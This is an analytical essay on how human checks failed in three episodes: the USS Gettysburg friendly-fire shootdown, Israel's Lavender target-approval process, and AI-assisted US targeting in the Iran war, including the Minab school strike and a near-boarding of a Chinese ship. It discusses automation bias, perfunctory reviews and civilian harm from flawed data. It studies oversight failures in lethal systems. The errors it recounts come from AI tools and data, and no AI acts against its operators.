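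The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. It was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. A helicopter was approaching the cruiser's deck at the time, and nobody had warned its pilots about the launch either.

The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Press accounts of the redacted report don't include the reason. Someone may have challenged the identification in time, which would make this the only successful check that night, or the crew may have stopped because they had already learned of their mistake.

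### What had failed

American warships have several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and most of them were faulty or limited that night. The table combines details from Shukla, Marine Corps Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Equipment | What it provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted reply from friendly aircraft | Five failures and resets in the previous five hours |
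| Link 16 | Positions and identities that aircraft report about themselves | Down for about three hours that evening, and unreliable for weeks |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Radar data pooled from ships and aircraft | Had known problems when the ship deployed |
| The cruiser's main radar | The ship's own view of the airspace | Reduced coverage for the helicopter landing until shortly before the launches |
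| Radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft | A view from above | Malfunctioning |

The investigation cited the "deficient condition" of the ship's identification and data-sharing equipment when it criticised the captain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) nevertheless says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, although it also describes the IFF malfunction.

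Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers with the Aegis combat system, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before a launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives the right reply. If so, this safeguard relied on the equipment that kept failing, and a lost reply left the ship free to fire.

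Eyer blames faults in the Aegis software that sometimes delayed IFF replies, aircraft's reports of their own positions, and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. He says the Navy delivered the software without telling the ship about the faults. Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the report came out, and relied on unnamed sources. A Navy official has since confirmed part of his account, telling TWZ that the IFF problem needed a software fix and also affected other types of ship.

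### Who knew about the faults

The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to distrust the IFF. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown, while a properly working system should have none. The strike group's standing orders required every ship to have working IFF, but nobody told the chain of command about the five failures in the last five hours before the shootdown.

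The watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF had failed. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

This makes the case an imperfect test of whether knowing about faults is enough. Many of the crew knew that the IFF often failed, but the operators looking at the two jets needed to know that it was failing at that moment. Recording a fault in a logbook doesn't help operators judge how much to trust the system if they haven't heard about the fault.

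An operator who knew about the fault would have interpreted a missing reply differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20 unidentified tracks near the carrier is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. Missiles never reply. If the IFF loses 1% of friendly replies, a track that gives no reply has about an 84% chance of being a missile. If the IFF loses half of them, the chance is only about 10%, but the operator sees the same thing on the screen.

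An operator who knew this would still have had to identify the track. Knowing about a fault gives people a reason to discount the machine's evidence but no other evidence to use instead, as the Army found with Patriot after the loss of the Tornado. Shukla argues that because IFF and the data links had known problems, the strike group needed tighter procedures for controlling its missiles. One such procedure might have been to ask the carrier by voice whether it had aircraft on approach, although a crew facing a real cruise missile would have had little time to wait for an answer.

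### Forceful backup

The Navy expects sailors who see a mistake coming to speak up firmly enough to stop it, a practice it calls "forceful backup". The investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide forceful backup.

Some of the contrary evidence was on the carrier, where approach controllers were expecting the first jet. Marine Corps Times reports that at 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact previously marked as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

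Eyer describes three more missed chances. An operator on the Gettysburg had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, but when the radar picked the jet up again, the crew labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button rather than speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. If Eyer's sources were right, the cruiser had received the correct identification in three ways before the captain fired.

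The strike group also operated under "command by negation", which lets subordinate commanders act on their own authority unless a superior overrules them, so a mistake could go ahead if the superior said nothing. The admiral therefore supervised the cruiser's captain much as a Patriot operator supervises the computer in automatic mode. The battle watch captain, who monitored the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators found that the admiral should have prevented the second shot.

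The second missile left about a minute after the first, which makes the five minutes less serious than they sound. After that, an order could at most have told the cruiser to break off an engagement already under way. Anyone on the carrier who heard the Gettysburg announce that it was engaging "track GB121" also had to work out that the track was one of the carrier's own jets, then reach the cruiser on a busy circuit.

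The claim that people had time to prevent the shootdown is more convincing for the hours before it. Sailors could have reported the IFF resets, told the incoming watch about them, and checked which aircraft were still flying. None of this would have required a junior sailor to contradict a captain during an attack.

Colleagues' challenges work best as a safeguard when the colleague knows something the decision-maker does not. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiments. The Truman's staff were better placed than a second person at the same console because they did not depend on the cruiser's display. The captain of the Sides had a similar advantage in 1988 but kept quiet.

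Speaking up may not be enough either. On the Vincennes, an officer raised the possibility that the track was a commercial flight, and the ship fired anyway. A stronger rule would require the captain to hold fire until someone had answered the objection. This could have saved the F/A-18, but if the track had been a missile, waiting to answer a mistaken objection could have left the ship too little time to defend itself. The Navy already has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it.

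### Training and fatigue

People are more likely to interrupt one another effectively if they have worked together, and the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because there were too few refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

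The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning the strike. Shukla writes that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. During the evening, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help defend the group. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

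The evidence on fatigue is thinner. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online says the investigation noted that fatigue may have contributed. Task & Purpose quotes a broader finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation. Neither article says how long the sailors had been awake or links a particular mistake to fatigue. The watch had also just changed, so the missing handover information is a better-supported explanation than fatigue.

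### The machine or the crew's expectations

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew relied on the system to identify friendly aircraft. When it displayed the jets as "unknown", they took this as evidence that the jets were hostile and concluded that they were missiles. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had accepted a recommendation from the computer. The Gettysburg crew's mistake is close to an omission error, except that the system failed to flag friendly aircraft rather than a problem.

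The crew's expectations also contributed to the mistake. The Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea only about three days earlier, so the crew had not spent weeks under attack. But the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023, and the strike group had just faced real cruise missiles. The Houthi response had come earlier than the crew expected, and there was some confusion about whether it was over.

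Scenario fulfilment, the explanation Fogarty's experts offered for the Vincennes, would fit here too. But the Gettysburg's crew could believe they were under attack without misreading a rising altitude or ignoring a friendly label, because the display had no such label for these jets.

According to Marine Corps Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The strike jets had, but some defending fighters, the refuelling aircraft and the E-2D were still in the air. This mistaken belief was probably the most damaging expectation, because anyone who held it had little reason to think an unknown track might be friendly.

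The blame can't be divided precisely between the equipment and the crew, because the accident probably wouldn't have happened without failures by both. If IFF had been working, the jet's reply would have corrected the mistaken belief that everyone had landed, and the mistake would have done little harm. An accurate list of aircraft still flying could have led the crew to suspect, even without a reply, that an unknown track descending towards the carrier was one of its own jets.

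### The repairs and the captain

Officials told TWZ that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that IFF repairs were still under way across the fleet. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. Better software should reduce the number of lost replies, but it will not ensure that a new watch learns about the next fault. Reliable handovers would help with that, as would a display that showed whether an aircraft had failed to reply or the IFF system was not working.

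Hodges left the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025. Several reports say the Navy "relieved" him, a word that can suggest dismissal but that the Navy also uses for an ordinary handover. Officials said the change was on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and Hodges had held the post for about two years. The U.S. Navy's notice, *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), does not mention the shootdown.

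The Navy has not published what action, if any, it took against him. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official says "all the operators involved" faced consequences, ranging from losing watch qualifications to procedures under military law. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude".

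## Lavender and the approval of targets in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military intelligence system that holds data on suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in the Gaza Strip. Israeli analysts used it to find people to bomb in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it. Unlike the crew of the Gettysburg, who hurried because they thought missiles were coming at them, the analysts were not under attack. By their own account, they hurried because their commanders wanted more targets.

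### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to find targets. They said that the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with data on a few confirmed militants and on a much larger population whose status they don't know. The software then calculates how closely each person resembles the confirmed militants, using data such as phone locations, payments and family ties.

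A high rating means that someone's data look like a militant's. According to the officers, the data of police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives sometimes did. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives", which would make such mistakes more likely.

Somebody also had to choose the rating above which a person became a potential target. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 names, but that its length depended on "where you set the bar". Officers lowered the threshold when there were too few names. The figure of 37,000 is therefore not an estimate of the number of militants.

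The officers said that in earlier wars the military had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after gathering evidence on each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's list and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why Lavender had selected someone.

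For junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the named person was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the military assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. B. listened for a male voice dozens of times a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice could catch women wrongly on the list, but it could not reveal these mistakes, so the approval of men was rubber-stamping.

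After approving a target, the military still estimated how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target entered his family home, so one wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

### The military's account

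The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that Lavender selects targets autonomously and that they have used it unlawfully. Their fullest reply is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, the database is not a list of confirmed targets, and analysts may not treat someone as a target only because he appears in it.

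Under the IDF's rules, a trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently and identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account. Every strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says that the software gives analysts only intelligence they could obtain without it, and that it reduces errors by making relevant information easier to find.

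In April 2024, the IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit. Ynetnews reported at the time that he credited AI with helping to detect Hamas rocket units in 2021. In footage obtained by +972 and Local Call, he said that his unit rated people by their similarity to known militants and then chose a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Because he spoke before the war, the lecture cannot show how carefully analysts reviewed names during the war.

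In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) argues that the IDF's and the officers' accounts are largely compatible. In both, Lavender gathers information about possible militants and a person formally approves each target. The IDF had not expressly denied the 20-second reviews. Elliott suggests that the IDF described how the process should work, while the officers described what people did.

A former military lawyer replied in the comments that Elliott had based a grave accusation on unnamed sources whose reliability he could not assess. Elliott answered that many of their claims matched the IDF's own statements. The objection still partly holds, because the IDF's statements do not confirm the sources' claims about how carefully people checked the names.

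### What later reporting added

Two newspaper investigations in December 2024 supported parts of both accounts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on a New York Times team's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which fits the IDF's description.

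Three officers told the Times that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF replied that this was not its policy, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Some officers, however, confirmed a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

The Washington Post found that analysts had originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction from Lavender. Two people said that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person confirmed that at times the only check was that the target was male. But the Post also reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20-second reviews were not universal.

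Officers gave conflicting dates, so it is unclear how long the shallowest reviews lasted. One told Abraham that the military stopped its mass bombing of junior militants after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said that the military did not approve wide use of Lavender's list until about two weeks into the war. Another said that everyone on the list went into the tracking software a few weeks after that.

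The newspaper reports make it much more likely that at least some units worked as B. described. They may not be fully independent of the first investigation, because an anonymous officer could have spoken to more than one outlet. None of the three investigations includes a log of how long reviewers spent on each name. Such a log would settle the matter, much as the data tapes did for the Vincennes. The Times reported that a military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes, but nobody had been charged at the time of the report.

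The work published in 2026 adds less to the evidence on review times. Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June paper that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war, but their facts about the system come partly from the earlier journalism. Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the military's methods. Because Abraham also broke the original story, the film is not a separate investigation. The IDF repeated its denial in an October update.

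### A time budget for 37,000 names

The table below illustrates how much work different reviews would take. It assumes that analysts reviewed all 37,000 names once, with 100 analysts on duty at all times. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock, enough for three shifts of 100.

| Time per name | Total work | Time needed by 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
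| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 19 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 77 days |

The analysts had other work, including reviewing buildings suggested by a second system, the Gospel, so each review would have taken longer. Spending half an hour on each name still looks achievable within weeks. Spending five hours on each would have taken months, and a military that required this would have had to find more analysts or strike fewer people.

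If 10% of the names were wrong, the full list would contain 3,700 wrong names. This is not an estimate of how many people the military killed by mistake, because it did not strike everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed people who were not on it.

The true error rate may also have been higher than 10%. The military got that figure from one sample, and each time officers lowered the threshold, they added people who looked less like known militants. The figure also depended on whom the checkers counted as a member of Hamas. One officer asked whether the term covered someone who helped the group without pay. The officers said that the military stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed the intended person, so it could not use those results to correct its estimate.

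If a half-hour review of each name had caught half of the mistakes, it would have removed 1,850 people from the list, any of whom might have been bombed at home with their families. The reviews would have taken 18,500 hours, or ten hours for each person removed.

### Volume in place of a countdown

An analyst who took half an hour to check a suspected junior militant risked losing track of him, but the delay would seldom have put the analyst in danger, whereas it could kill a Patriot operator checking a real missile.

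Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the attack. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. An officer told Abraham about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved out with his family by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building.

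The military did face a different kind of urgency. A senior officer told the Times that military leaders believed Israel's existence was under threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon. They wanted to hit Hamas hard and quickly, so they needed targets.

*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a published account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the military did not have 5,000 approved targets.

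Officers told the Times that the air force got through much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days. Five said the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day. B. recalled superiors shouting at his team to bring them more.

Before the war, Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. AI can speed up the finding, but this sends more names to the people doing the approving. The military then has to add reviewers, strike fewer of the people on the list or spend less time on each name. The officers said it spent less time on each name.

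### Automation bias or a decision to check less

Some of the testimony sounds like automation bias. B. said the machine had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Analysts checked less as Lavender kept appearing to be right, much as people do with reliable aids in experiments. Unlike the Patriot crews, they could also check other evidence. According to the Post, an analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it.

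Knowing about the 10% error rate does not rule out automation bias, because Skitka's students also followed an aid they knew could be wrong. But nobody had excused the students from looking at the gauges, whereas the Israeli officers said their superiors had told them they did not have to examine the intelligence and had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

The officers also said that the military accepted the errors. One said that it treated mistakes "statistically". Another defended this, saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the military had to accept the risk of attacking the wrong person. If this is accurate, someone had already decided how many errors to tolerate by the time the reviewer opened the file.

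The order of events supports this explanation. According to the Times, at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Several experts quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also emphasize human choices. Still, analysts could hardly have produced tens of thousands of names so quickly without the software.

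The IDF's denial makes automation bias a more plausible explanation. If the rules required an independent examination throughout, analysts who relied on a listing alone were breaking them, perhaps out of misplaced trust or haste, and their superiors failed to stop them. But this doesn't easily explain the male-voice check. Individual analysts who trusted the machine too much would probably have skipped different things, whereas the officers described a standard procedure. On the evidence so far, a decision to check less explains the shallowest reviews better than automation bias does, though the bias may have made that decision easier to accept.

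Commanders further along the process may not have been able to correct a wrong name. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from software and from human sources. A commander could still have rejected a strike because it would kill too many civilians, but he might have had to rely on the people asking for his approval to identify the target, as Admiral Less did in 1988.

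B.'s argument for preferring a machine to grieving soldiers is serious, since anger can distort a hurried judgement. But none of the reports gives an error rate for the older manual process, so there is no way to tell whether Lavender was more accurate. The military could also have used both, since careful analysts could have removed some of the machine's errors.

Rejecting a doubtful name would have made little difference to the military when thousands of others were waiting. One officer said that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target". Training analysts to resist automation bias would have helped little under the orders the officers described, because an analyst who knew what to look for would still have been under pressure to approve the name in 20 seconds.

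## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military databases listed the building as part of a base, although it had been a school for about ten years. Reviewers left the entry unchanged in several reviews over a period of years before the war, when they had no wartime pressure to hurry. The Israeli officers who used Lavender, by contrast, described reviewing each name in about 20 seconds.

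*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the attack. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and had once belonged to the base. When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they asked parents by phone to collect their children early. Some children were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

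Counts of the dead range from 157 to more than 170. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media first reported about 150 deaths and later 168. A United Nations mission reported 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the figure of over 170 without citing a source. Airwars' count of 157 is the best supported because it lists the dead by name, but it is a minimum.

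### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The company Palantir later developed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that shows satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence on one display. According to Klare, it can list targets by type, rank them by importance and propose which unit and weapon should strike each one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and could now use a single system for every step from identifying a target to striking it.

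In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's AI model Claude to an existing system. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude had a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents.

Maven lets a much smaller team produce many more targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a senior official's claim that 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That claim covers output but not how many mistakes each group made, and a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

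US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven had suggested roughly that number. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. Approving each target could have taken longer, since people can work in parallel and planners choose fixed sites like the Minab compound in advance. But officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time for additional confirmation and that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

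### How the school stayed on the list

By 2017, the school apparently had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike.

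A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. If that is right, someone in American intelligence had noticed more than new walls and already knew the decisive fact.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

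Old satellite imagery explains less of the mistake than it seems to. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared, so the school was probably visible. Albergotti's sources called the changes subtle, and a reviewer who did not compare the picture with an older one had little reason to doubt the label in the database. The reviewer could also have searched the internet, where the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

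Another safeguard had weakened. The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the work of updating it. Torpey reports that the Defense Department's staff working to reduce civilian harm fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command, which ran the war, cut its team from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

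The military therefore had general warnings that its targeting data were out of date, including a critical report on MIDB by Congress's audit office in 2020. The published accounts do not describe a commander who received a specific warning about the school and overrode it. They also do not establish whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

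The UN mission judged the failure more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the US had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The US could have been aware of that risk without anyone knowing about the school, because a commander who knew that the data behind 1,000 targets were old would realize that some of the targets were probably wrong.

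### Several approvals and one unchecked fact

Many people normally check a planned target. Albergotti explains that Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, that military lawyers review the list, and that reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander then decides whether to attack.

The people who review a strike mostly answer different questions. A lawyer may ask whether the law allows an attack on a Revolutionary Guard base, a planner may ask which missile would destroy it, and a commander may ask whether it is important enough to hit on the first day. All three can answer correctly and still approve an attack on a school, because each assumes the building is part of the base.

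Each approval also makes the next person less likely to question that fact. Someone who sees that lawyers and planners have passed a target may reasonably presume that one of them checked what the building was. If everyone presumes this, nobody checks, and the signatures on the file look like confirmation. In 2003, two Patriot batteries confirmed to each other in much the same way a missile that did not exist.

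Suppose that ten targets on a hypothetical list of 1,000 are really civilian buildings, and that three people review the whole list in turn.

| What the three reviewers consult | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| Three independent sources, each revealing half of the errors | About 1 |
| The same photographs, which reveal half of the errors | 5 |
| Only the database entry | 10 |

In the second case, the first reviewer finds everything visible in the photographs, and the other two add nothing. In the third case, thirty reviewers would do no better than three, and extra time would help only if they spent it looking at something other than the entry.

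### Human error or overreliance on Maven

In the first reports, sources blamed people for the mistake. On 11 March the New York Times quoted officials who blamed human error in wartime and said new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the intelligence staff who built the target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

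In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. According to Torpey, they listed three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven. Planners had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

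Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. According to two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. If so, Palantir was relying on Maven's users to check the records, but those users were relying on Maven to do it.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the false entry and failed to correct it years before anyone used Maven to plan this war. The overreliance came later, when some users treated a Maven recommendation as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an omission error, since they took the absence of a warning to mean there was no problem.

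It is harder to tell whether the school would have survived without Maven. The site was already in the database, so planners working by hand might well have chosen it too. They would probably have hit fewer targets on the first day, and someone might have had time to search for the site online. But earlier reviewers also missed the school, and they were not rushing through 1,000 targets. The evidence for overreliance comes from anonymous officials, who said that "some" personnel relied too heavily on Maven. The public accounts do not establish how many did, or whether they handled this target.

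Even a thorough inquiry may struggle to establish what AI contributed to a strike if nobody recorded it at the time. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said publicly that algorithms helped identify the targets that night. When Airwars and the Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes.

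### What the United States has acknowledged

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the results in July. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

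Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a further Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the inquiry's release before 3 November. It was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision to strike. He may well be right, but a person can make the final decision without checking what the building is.

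The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said that nobody would ever be able to establish what happened. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. In 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to admit that an American missile had killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details.

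### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account, which came from four people familiar with the episode. The intelligence report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

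An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer about what the ship was carrying was wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this answer up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military.

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying and did not specify where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) adds that the CNN report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error came to light.

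Keating nevertheless calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, depending on whether the manifest intelligence contradicted the chatbot and whether the analyst looked at it. It fits the people preparing the boarding less well, because they had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and may not have known that it relied on a chatbot's answer.

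Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their information came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. The report's standard format probably made this worse for its readers. One American intelligence agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated material, but CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying such material.

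Unlike in the reviews of the Minab site, the officials who stopped the boarding went back to the evidence behind the report. They also had one ship to consider rather than 1,000 targets.

### The new checks and the objections to them

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

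Public information is probably the most useful addition. A system that automatically compared each target with Google Maps would have had a good chance of catching this mistake, because the school was listed there by name. The comparison takes a computer little time, so it could cover thousands of targets, too many for any team to search for by hand. It would also supply evidence from outside the military's own database, and the earlier reviews seem to have lacked such evidence.

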